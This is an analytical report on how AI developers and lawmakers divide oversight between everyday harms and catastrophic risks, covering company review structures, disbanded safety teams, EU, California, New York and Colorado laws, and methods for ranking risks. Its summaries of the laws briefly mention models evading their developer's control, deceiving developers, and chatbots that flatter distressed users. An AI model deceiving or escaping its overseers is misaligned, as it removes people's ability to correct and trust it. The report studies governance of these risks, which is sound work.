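OpenAI and Anthropic escalate frontier risks to their leadership through a separate process that has named officials and ends in a formal decision. Their specialists in everyday harms have less formal power. OpenAI consults an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on topics including mental health and parental controls. When it announced the council in October 2025, OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions, so the council cannot hold back a chatbot that does badly on self-harm tests. The board's Safety and Security Committee might be able to, since its remit is not limited to catastrophic risks, but someone would have to bring the problem to it.

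Anthropic's Safeguards team enforces the rules on how people may use the company's models and helps investigate serious incidents. It handles fraud and harassment as well as attempts to build weapons, so the company does not fully separate present-day harms from catastrophic risks. The team can ban an account, but under the scaling policy the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive have the power to approve a model. No published rule requires either of them to hold back a model that flatters distressed users.

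Microsoft has gone further than either company in building one structure for both kinds of risk. Its Office of Responsible AI oversees sensitive uses, and a team that follows the company-wide Standard should arrive at the same expectations that the separate frontier framework sets. Responsible AI "champions" in the product groups help engineers apply the rules day to day, and leaders in each division put policy changes into practice. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice-presidents from every part of the business. The council takes part in quarterly oversight meetings, and the programme's leaders regularly brief the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee.

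This design has practical advantages. Warnings about discrimination and hacking can reach the same vice-presidents, who also control the staff needed to fix the problems. Engineers get early advice through the Office's Emerging Technologies programme. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the Standard, and their involvement should make it easier to apply.

The disadvantage is that the challengers are close to the people they challenge. A champion works in a product group with its own launch dates, and the vice-presidents on the council run the businesses that the rules constrain. Critics of the three lines model have seen specialists in banks gradually adopt the risk-takers' attitudes.

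It is also hard to tell how much power the Office has to stop a project. Microsoft describes its role in sensitive cases as oversight and guidance, and the published case counts don't settle the question. The company does sometimes turn down business because of present-day harms. In 2019 Smith said it had refused to supply face recognition to a California law enforcement agency because the technology would have misidentified women and minorities too often. It is unclear whether specialists could have forced that refusal on an unwilling president.

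IBM builds some models of its own, but much of its business consists of fitting AI into other organisations' systems. It often has to decide whether to supply a particular system to a particular client, and a capability threshold is little help with that. According to a 2021 World Economic Forum case study, each IBM business unit has an AI ethics "focal point", an employee who handles low-risk cases and passes harder ones to a central AI Ethics Board. The board has a role in decisions as well as in review, which is more than OpenAI gives its well-being council. But its members work for IBM, so it is not independent in the way an auditor should be.

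Involving more departments does not guarantee a better decision. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved a rulebook that allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. An independent auditor might have questioned that rule.

### Closing teams and moving people

Companies have broken up teams that worked on present harms as well as teams that worked on future catastrophes. Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven. In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the rest as part of 10,000 job cuts. Microsoft replied that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible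 AI in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, which it kept.

Platformer also obtained a recording from the time of the reorganisation, in which a Microsoft vice-president told staff that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Scott also co-leads the Responsible AI Council. This dual role is not improper, since someone senior has to weigh speed against caution, but it means the council depends on its leaders' willingness to slow down their own plans.

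Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most members to generative AI products and others to the group that builds the underlying computing systems. Meta said that it would keep investing in safe and responsible development, and that the former members would still support this work across the company. By most accounts, the team was already weak. It had lost people earlier in the year, had little autonomy, and had to negotiate at length to put its ideas into practice.

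OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on catastrophic risk, had much stronger public backing. The company set it up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research. That October, as Miles Brundage left the company, OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI.

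Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all gave much the same explanation, that the work would continue among the people who build the technology. OpenAI gave it again in September 2025, when it moved its Model Behavior team into the larger group that refines models after their main training. The team of about 14 researchers worked on sycophancy, among other problems.

This explanation has some merit. A researcher who works alongside the engineers may be able to correct a model's flattery before the model is finished, while a separate team might only get to write a critical memo afterwards. But the researcher then reports to a manager whose main job is to release the model.

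Integration does not protect the work from cuts either. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its assessments of privacy and other product risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. In October Meta laid off staff in its risk organisation, saying that the review programme had matured and now relied more on automated controls. These reviewers were already part of the ordinary product launch process, as advocates of integration recommend. Microsoft uses a similar questionnaire, but specialists still review its sensitive cases.

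Companies have also dismissed employees who had raised objections, though the reasons are disputed. In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denied, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. A Google DeepMind engineer brought a legal claim that the company had unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether either dismissal was punishment for dissent, but colleagues with doubts of their own may conclude that it was.

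Protecting employees who report problems is therefore an important backstop, especially for reviewers without a veto. The Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies out of ten, giving Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Every company scored zero on checking for retaliation after an investigation ends. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their full policies. Anthropic's mainly covers breaches of its scaling policy, so it may give less help to an employee worried about how its chatbot, Claude, handles suicidal users than to one worried about weapons.

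A separate team is probably easier to remove, because a company can eliminate its name, budget and leader in a single announcement. Its removal is also easier for outsiders to notice. If Microsoft had placed its ethics staff in product groups from the start and gradually reduced their numbers, outsiders might never have heard about it. The known cases must therefore overrepresent separate teams, and are not enough to determine which design loses more people.

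A better predictor of a team's survival may be whether products can launch without it. Designers could ignore the ethics and society team, and OpenAI could release models without waiting for Superalignment's research. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer each have a written role in the approval process, and all three have outlasted the teams that closed. These are only a few cases, though, and Meta's risk reviewers also had a role in the process until the company automated much of it. Google's older councils have also disappeared from its framework, and Google has not publicly explained why.

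Even when a reviewer's role is set out in writing, the people who control the document can change it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) addresses this problem for internal auditors by making the board responsible for hiring and firing the head of audit, approving the audit plan and providing the resources for it. A company could give the same protection to the people who review its models for everyday and catastrophic harms. Executives might still overrule the reviewers, but they would need the board's agreement to remove them.

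## How laws and government commitments shape company priorities

Companies do some of their risk work voluntarily and the rest because the law requires it. Discrimination in hiring, fraud and misuse of personal data were illegal in most countries well before generative AI, but those laws mostly forbid an outcome and leave companies to decide how to avoid it. Newer AI laws also specify what companies must test, what they must publish and whom they must tell after an accident. This probably shifts priorities toward the required work, because missing a filing deadline carries a penalty, while a bias that nobody tested for may never be discovered.

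The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Who must comply | Harms covered | Internal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: uses | First bans since February 2025; high-risk duties postponed, mostly to December 2027 | Companies that build or use AI systems in the EU | Discrimination, unsafe products, violations of rights | Risk management, data checks, records, human oversight |
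| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Model tests, mitigations, incident reports, security |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties reserved for large ones | Catastrophic risk | Published framework, risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower channel |
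| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same developers | Catastrophic risk, defined as in California | Similar to California, with faster incident reports |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Rewritten in May 2026, takes effect in January 2027 | Companies that build or use tools for major decisions about people | Unfair or unexplained decisions | Notices, explanations, human review |
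| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Six companies | Mainly hacking and loss of control over models | Safety team, controls, outside auditor, board committee |

### Two tracks in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act regulates uses and models separately. It bans a few uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. High-risk uses, including hiring, credit and exam marking, are legal but heavily regulated. A company that builds a hiring tool must manage the tool's risks throughout its life, examine the training data for bias, keep records and allow a person to oversee the results. Companies generally have to disclose that their chatbots are machines, and the Act adds few or no requirements for most other software.

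The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the duties until 2 December 2027 for hiring and most other listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. They also agreed to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, which would cover the kind of harm that Grok caused.

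The delay did not apply to general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must test the model, including with hostile prompts, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

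The Act defines systemic risk broadly. The risk must be specific to the most capable models, but it can arise from a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and it includes effects on fundamental rights. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single event. A chatbot that harmed a small share of a very large number of users could therefore pose a systemic risk in principle.

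### Discrimination in the code of practice

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the Act.

The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The third, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a second list of risks that were optional for companies to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that making these assessments voluntary was dangerous and undemocratic. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, also objected to the weaker treatment of fundamental rights.

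A reasonable argument for the change is that the Act's definition covers only risks specific to highly capable models, and a crude hiring tool can discriminate just as badly as an advanced one. But some of the bias in a product comes from the underlying model, and the high-risk rules meant to cover many such products have now been delayed by more than a year.

The final text of July 2025 partly reversed the change. Every signatory must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include discrimination, risks to public mental health and sexual images made without consent. The company decides which of the other risks it finds are systemic and must fully assess only those, so a company that wants to avoid the work has a reason to decide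 that a risk is not systemic.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the EU AI Act still binds it.

Naming a risk in the European code seems to have changed what companies track. Microsoft and OpenAI both linked their decisions to resume tracking manipulation in 2026 to new legal requirements. Neither California's law nor New York's mentions manipulation, so the code is the most likely reason. Discrimination lost its place in the code, and none of the frontier frameworks compared earlier gained a threshold for it. Two risks are not much evidence, however, and companies may have found manipulation a better fit for tests they already ran.

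### Catastrophe as California and New York define it

The Governor of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if it meets all of these conditions:

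1. It is foreseeable and material, and comes from a frontier developer's building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model.
2. The model would contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. A fall in share prices doesn't count.
3. The harm would come from a single incident.
4. In that incident the model would give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or evade the control of its developer or user; or act with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

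The law excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

The last condition narrows the definition at least as much as the casualty threshold does. If a criminal with modest skills used a model to attack a power grid and directed it at every step, the attack might not qualify under SB 53, because a person supervised the model throughout. Microsoft and OpenAI both test for this kind of help. A thousand suicides linked to a chatbot would not meet the third or fourth condition. The example of severe harm in OpenAI's governance framework follows this definition.

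A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later retraining, which is ten times the European figure. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large developers must publish a framework and review it every year. It must set out, among other things, their capability thresholds, mitigations, use of outside assessors and internal governance. They must also publish a summary of the risk assessment with each new frontier model. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company.

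SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but it doesn't set a level of danger at which the company must stop. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the company can still change that promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore allows a rewrite like Anthropic's in February 2026. It may even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a precise threshold is easier to break than a general statement of intent.

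Incident reporting has a lower threshold. A frontier developer must tell the state within 15 days if it loses control of a model and even one person is injured, or if a model deceives the developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law also strengthens whistleblower protections, mainly for employees who assess, manage or address the risk of these critical incidents. A specialist worried about chatbots' effects on teenagers would usually have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reports a problem, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

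The California Assembly analysed an earlier draft of the law that set the threshold at more than 100 people and would have made audits compulsory from 2030. The enacted law lowered the number to 50 but dropped the audit requirement, so developers only have to explain how they use outside assessors.

New York's RAISE Act was first designed separately from California's law but ended up close to it. The governor first signed the act on 19 December 2025, and the final amendment followed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically and require the same frameworks and transparency reports.

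The differences are mostly in enforcement. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and large developers will fund the office. They must also file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.

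### Colorado starts from the individual

Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Colorado's law was the most ambitious of these when the governor signed it in May 2024. It covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in, important decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance or healthcare. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as age, race or disability. The law applied even if a tool discriminated against only one person, regardless of the computing power behind it.

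Developers and the companies that used their tools would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. An employer would have had to run a risk-management programme, carry out regular impact assessments, and let rejected applicants appeal. Following NIST's risk management framework would have helped a company defend itself. The law came about as close as any American law had to requiring a general responsible-AI programme.

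That version never took effect. Colorado postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act. The new law requires companies to tell people when an automated tool influences a major decision, explain an unfavourable result, and let them correct errors and ask for human review. It drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments.

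Suppose a hiring tool built on a frontier model wrongly rejects 10,000 older applicants. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would require nothing, because nobody died and the tool did none of the things those laws list. Colorado's original law would have required the developer and the employers to look for bias in advance. Its replacement requires an explanation for each applicant, which may help some of them, but someone who sees only their own rejection is unlikely to spot the pattern. Age discrimination laws still apply, so the employers could lose in court, but no one has to test the tool for this bias before it goes on sale.

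Colorado and the European Union have weakened or postponed rules on everyday decisions, while most duties for frontier models have stayed on schedule. This may be partly because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and many had already published frameworks, whereas a law on hiring tools affects thousands of employers that have never done this kind of work.

### The White House Accord

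On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. Microsoft did not sign.

The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls are supposed to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. Oversight staff should have enough power to "ensure models do not hack or access technical systems", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers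 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates that the companies and the administration have since agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

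This would be a large change for xAI, which had named no one to such a role. But Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company sets its own standards, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant with weak ones.

There is also no penalty for missing a date. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. A public promise with a deadline still puts some pressure on executives, and it may help a safety team get more of their time this winter. But most of that pressure applies to work other than consumer protection. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball points out, left out the Federal Trade Commission, which handles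 consumer protection.

### Google's case for separate regimes

Google's proposal would make the division between frontier risks and everyday harms permanent. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which the company published in June 2026, argues that the national-security risks of frontier models and the social effects of widely deployed AI "demand different solutions and different regulatory regimes".

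It proposes a new body for frontier models, the frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO). The industry would fund it and hold some seats on its board, and a federal agency would supervise it, much as happens with the body that oversees American stockbrokers. It could pay market salaries and employ people with security clearances. Before releasing a substantially new model, a company would attest that it had followed its own framework. An independent auditor would check this once a year, at first looking only at procedure. Once the FARO had developed technical standards, auditors could test compliance with those too. The company could respond to the findings before the auditor finalised the report and sent it confidentially to the FARO.

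For everyday AI, Google starts from the principle that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it. It argues that the government should apply existing laws to what systems do, and amend them where evidence shows a gap. Google also proposes in the paper that chatbots be required to respond to signs of self-harm by pausing and pointing the user to help, and that platforms be required to avoid encouraging emotional dependency in children. These rules would make compulsory some of the work that companies now do by choice.

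The case for separation is partly practical. The two kinds of risk need different expertise, and equality regulators don't need to see classified intelligence. A frontier regulator that also had to settle copyright disputes might never have time to address pathogens. Existing law also has courts, precedents and remedies that a new regulator would need years to build.

But the plan also suits Google, because companies would help govern the body that regulates their most dangerous products, and most of their ordinary products would face no new regulator. Google's president of global affairs describes the frontier audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), but the white paper says that companies could eventually have to undergo substantive audits.

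### What escapes between two regimes

Gondwe (2026) objects in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that many of AI's harms fit neither category. They come from dependency and repeated small decisions, and may involve several companies, so nobody can identify when someone broke the law. Existing laws mostly depend on identifying a specific act, a victim and a responsible institution. One example is a local newsroom that loses readers and advertising because chatbots summarise its reporting, though no chatbot clearly copies any one article. Another is a workplace where managers use automated tools to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals. Each decision seems minor, but together they shift power away from the staff.

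This objection is stronger for some harms than for others. American discrimination law can already address a pattern, because courts can consider whether a practice excludes one group far more than another, even if nobody intended it. But in April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so weak enforcement may mean that "existing law" offers less protection than it appears to. Gondwe's newsroom is harder to classify, since a business can lose customers to a new technology without anyone having wronged it.

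Manipulation is probably a better example of a harm that the plan would miss. Google's own frontier framework has a critical level for it, but the benchmarks Google proposes for the frontier regulator cover only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The other half of the plan deals with false information mainly through watermarks and labels, which show where an image or recording came from but don't stop a chatbot from gradually talking someone into a belief. That half also has no separate heading for bias, although the paper asks for human oversight of important employment decisions.

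Lawsuits and state laws may address some of the remaining harms. Duball reports that state legislatures are concentrating on chatbots and automated decisions, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. The threat of a large claim may make a company take self-harm among users more seriously than any framework has. But a lawsuit generally comes after the injury, and it works best for a family that can identify the product and show what it did.

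Gondwe is open to a frontier regulator but wants it to have a board with a public-interest majority, funding fixed by law and public summaries of its audits. He also wants rules for everyday AI to cover who can appeal an automated decision, as well as whether an output is harmful. These changes would improve both regimes, but they would not settle which regulator handles a harm that each thinks is the other's responsibility.

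Covering present-day harms and catastrophic risks in one law doesn't ensure that developers must assess both. The EU's Act covers both hiring tools and frontier models, but large-scale discrimination was dropped from the risks that every developer must assess. New York's office can already share reports of critical incidents with other parts of government, but developers don't have to send it reports about chatbots that encourage self-harm. Requiring the office to accept such reports and refer them to an agency that could act might help more than a single law, because a company would find it harder to leave the problem without a team responsible for it.

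## Rules for weighing frequent harms against rare catastrophes

A company that obeys every AI law still has to decide where the rest of its safety budget goes, and the laws offer little help. The European code of practice tells developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. It does not define them, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on what they are. A company therefore needs its own rule for comparing a harm that happens every day with one that may never happen. Five are plausible:

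- *Expected loss*: multiply each harm's probability by its size, and put the largest result first.
- *Maximum tolerable probability*: decide in advance how likely the worst outcomes may be, and deal first with any risk above that limit.
- *Severity first*: start with the gravest harms, considering how bad they are, how many people they affect and whether anyone can put them right.
- *Greatest reduction per dollar*: spend each dollar where it prevents the most harm.
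- *Fixed minimum share*: reserve part of the budget for each kind of risk.

### An invented example

Suppose a company's products create two risks (all the figures are invented). Harm A is a fault in a payments assistant that costs 10,000 people $2,000 each every year, or $20 million. Harm B is an attack on infrastructure, carried out with the help of the company's model, that would do $100 billion of damage. The chance of B in any year is 1 in 10,000, so its expected loss is:

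*$100 billion × 1/10,000 = $10 million a year*

Under the expected-loss rule, A comes first because its expected loss is twice B's. But B overtakes A if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000, since $100 billion divided by 5,000 is $20 million, which is A's expected loss. Ranking the two therefore requires knowing B's probability to within a factor of two, which is very difficult for an attack that has never happened.

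### How well can anyone estimate the odds?

Some researchers are trying to produce such estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step method for turning a model's test results into figures such as expected annual damage. Analysts split an attack into parts, such as the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each step and the damage they do. Experts then estimate how much a model with given test scores would change each part. One advantage is that analysts can check the results against real losses. If the method predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses do not change, they know something needs fixing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to hacking and, because expert time is scarce, also tries language models as simulated experts.

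The inputs to these rules are weak, however. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts, who agreed that benchmarks show whether a model has an ability but not how often people will use it to do harm. Incident records often omit AI's part in an attack, and experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from.

Most current risk models also assume that their parts vary independently, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Suppose an attack has five steps and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. If the same skill gets the attacker through every step, the chance could be as high as 50 per cent. That is a sixteenfold difference, and a twofold difference is enough to reverse the order of A and B.

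*Dark Speculation* (2025) makes the more basic objection that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list of outcomes is incomplete. This objection is more convincing for loss of control than for an attack on a power grid, because engineers can at least describe the steps of such an attack.

Expected loss has another problem, which better data might not solve. Suppose someone proposes a third harm, human extinction, with a probability of 1 in a billion each year. If the company values 8 billion lives at $10 million each, the loss is $80 quadrillion and the expected loss is $80 million a year, four times that of A. Nobody could show that the true probability was 1 in a billion rather than 1 in a trillion, so whoever imagined the largest disaster could end up controlling the budget. The company could ignore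 probabilities below some threshold, but setting the threshold would require judgement. This is not an argument against working on extinction if there is evidence that the chance is much higher.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

Setting a maximum probability for a catastrophe removes the need to weigh it against more frequent harms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries use such limits, which it calls risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, companies whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing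 it until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

Suppose the company in the example accepts no more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion loss. B's risk is ten times that limit, so the company must deal with it first, however much harm A does. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, B would be acceptable, and the company would have no guidance on how much to spend on A.

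The result therefore depends heavily on the chosen limit, and existing industries don't agree on one. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. Regulators can set a limit by looking at the risks people already accept when they drive, by weighing costs against benefits, or by copying another industry, as most seem to have done.

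Whether a risk falls within a limit also depends on what counts as a single risk. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI company could make B look acceptable by dividing it into ten scenarios, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, and checking them separately. Risks can also add up across an industry without any company trying to hide them. If ten companies each create an independent risk of 1 in 100,000, the public faces a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000.

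Koessler and colleagues don't think risk estimates are reliable enough for a risk threshold to decide a release by itself. They recommend that companies use a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose ten groups a year would attempt the attack in B. To keep the total chance of success below 1 in 100,000, each attempt must have less than a 1 in a million chance. The company would estimate how skilled a model must be to raise an attempt's chance above that level, and set its capability threshold there. Testers can observe a model's skill, but which level of skill corresponds to a one-in-a-million chance remains largely guesswork.

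This still seems better than a capability threshold with no stated risk behind it, because outsiders can see what the company is trying to achieve and question the reasoning. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for executives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process, in which organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they analyse particular risks.

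A risk limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts to estimate the likelihood of separate steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so that no one can easily skew the overall estimate.

Companies have done little to set rules for weighing frequent harms against rare catastrophes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the twelve frameworks it assessed in 2025 stated an acceptable level of risk as a combination of probability and severity, or documented a process for choosing one. OpenAI, for example, put numbers on severe harm but did not make clear what probability of it would be acceptable.

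*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers and companies should not choose acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and calls for public deliberation followed by enforceable technical standards. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set limits, but encourage companies to start experimenting now. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a sensible way to begin, which is to cover a few scenarios and make each threshold specific enough for different evaluators to reach the same verdict.

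### Severity first

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, start from the severity of a harm rather than its probability. Under *Guiding Principle 24*, as published by Global NAPs, a business that cannot address every harm to human rights at once should begin with the most severe, or with those that delay would make impossible to remedy. According to the UN commentary in Shift's *Pillar 2*, severity depends on a harm's "scale, scope and irremediable character", where scale means how grave the harm is and scope means how many people it affects.

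The dollar figures in the example are not enough to apply this rule. If B would cut power to hospitals and kill patients, it is clearly more serious than A, and nobody could fully repair the harm. But B's $100 billion might be mostly lost trade that insurers repay, while A takes rent money from people who then lose their homes. In that case, A should arguably come first. The rule's main advantage is that a company has to find out what happens to people in order to apply it.

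It also suits some present-day harms that a total in money would understate. A death linked to a chatbot cannot be remedied, and more people may die if the company delays fixing the fault.

Principle 24 covers potential harms as well as actual ones, but its wording does not mention probability. A company that followed it literally could prioritize the worst imaginable disaster on almost no evidence, even more easily than if it ranked harms by expected loss. Scale and scope can also conflict. One death is graver than a $2,000 loss, but the Principles provide no way to compare one death with 10,000 such losses.

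Ranking risks by severity can put present harms alongside future catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The 272 experts placed false information among the most severe risks, along with dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and competitive pressure between developers.

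### What the next dollar buys

A large harm may be expensive to reduce and a smaller one cheap, so the size of a harm is a poor guide to spending. Suppose every $1 million that the company spends on A prevents a tenth of the original loss. Every $1 million spent on B halves whatever probability remains. The yearly savings would be:

| Spending on one harm | Loss prevented if spent on A | Expected loss prevented if spent on B |
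|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Second $1 million | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Third $1 million | $2 million | $1.25 million |

The company should spend its first $2 million on B, even though A is the larger harm, and its third million on A. The rule therefore divides the budget between the two harms.

The reverse is also possible. If B's probability were 1 in 4,000, its expected loss would be $25 million, more than A's. But if spending $1 million on B reduced that loss by only 4 per cent, it would prevent $1 million of expected loss, while spending the same amount on A would prevent $2 million. The company should then spend the money on A.

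This rule probably gives the best answer to the question a budget manager faces. But it has the same problem with probabilities as expected loss, and it also requires someone to estimate another unknown, how much each safeguard helps.

Putting everything in dollars can also hide who is hurt. Measured by lost earnings, a hiring tool that wrongly rejects an engineer does far more damage than one that wrongly rejects a cleaner, although the cleaner may be much less able to cope. A loss of $20 million looks the same whether it falls on one bank or on 10,000 families. A company can partly correct for this by giving more weight to harms to vulnerable people. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must already meet stricter risk limits around schools, hospitals and prisons.

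Benefits are also hard to price. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators adopted aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, using company revenue to measure the benefits. For AI, this would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery, because that value may never appear in the developer's revenue.

### Reserving a share for each

A fixed minimum share protects a company against its own bad estimates. Suppose the company has $2 million and must spend half on each harm. It prevents $5 million of expected loss from B and $2 million from A, or $7 million in total. Spending all of it on B would have prevented $7.5 million, so the fixed share costs $500,000 if the estimates are right.

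Now suppose B's true probability is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the estimate. Spending both millions on B would prevent only $750,000 of loss, while splitting them equally would prevent $2.5 million. The equal split prevents slightly less loss if the estimate for B is right, but much more if the estimate is far too high.

One objection is that any share is arbitrary. Nothing in the example makes half better than a third, and a share that is sensible one year may be wasteful the next. Managers can also meet a quota by relabelling existing work. A promised share does not always reach the people it was meant for, as one leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team complained.

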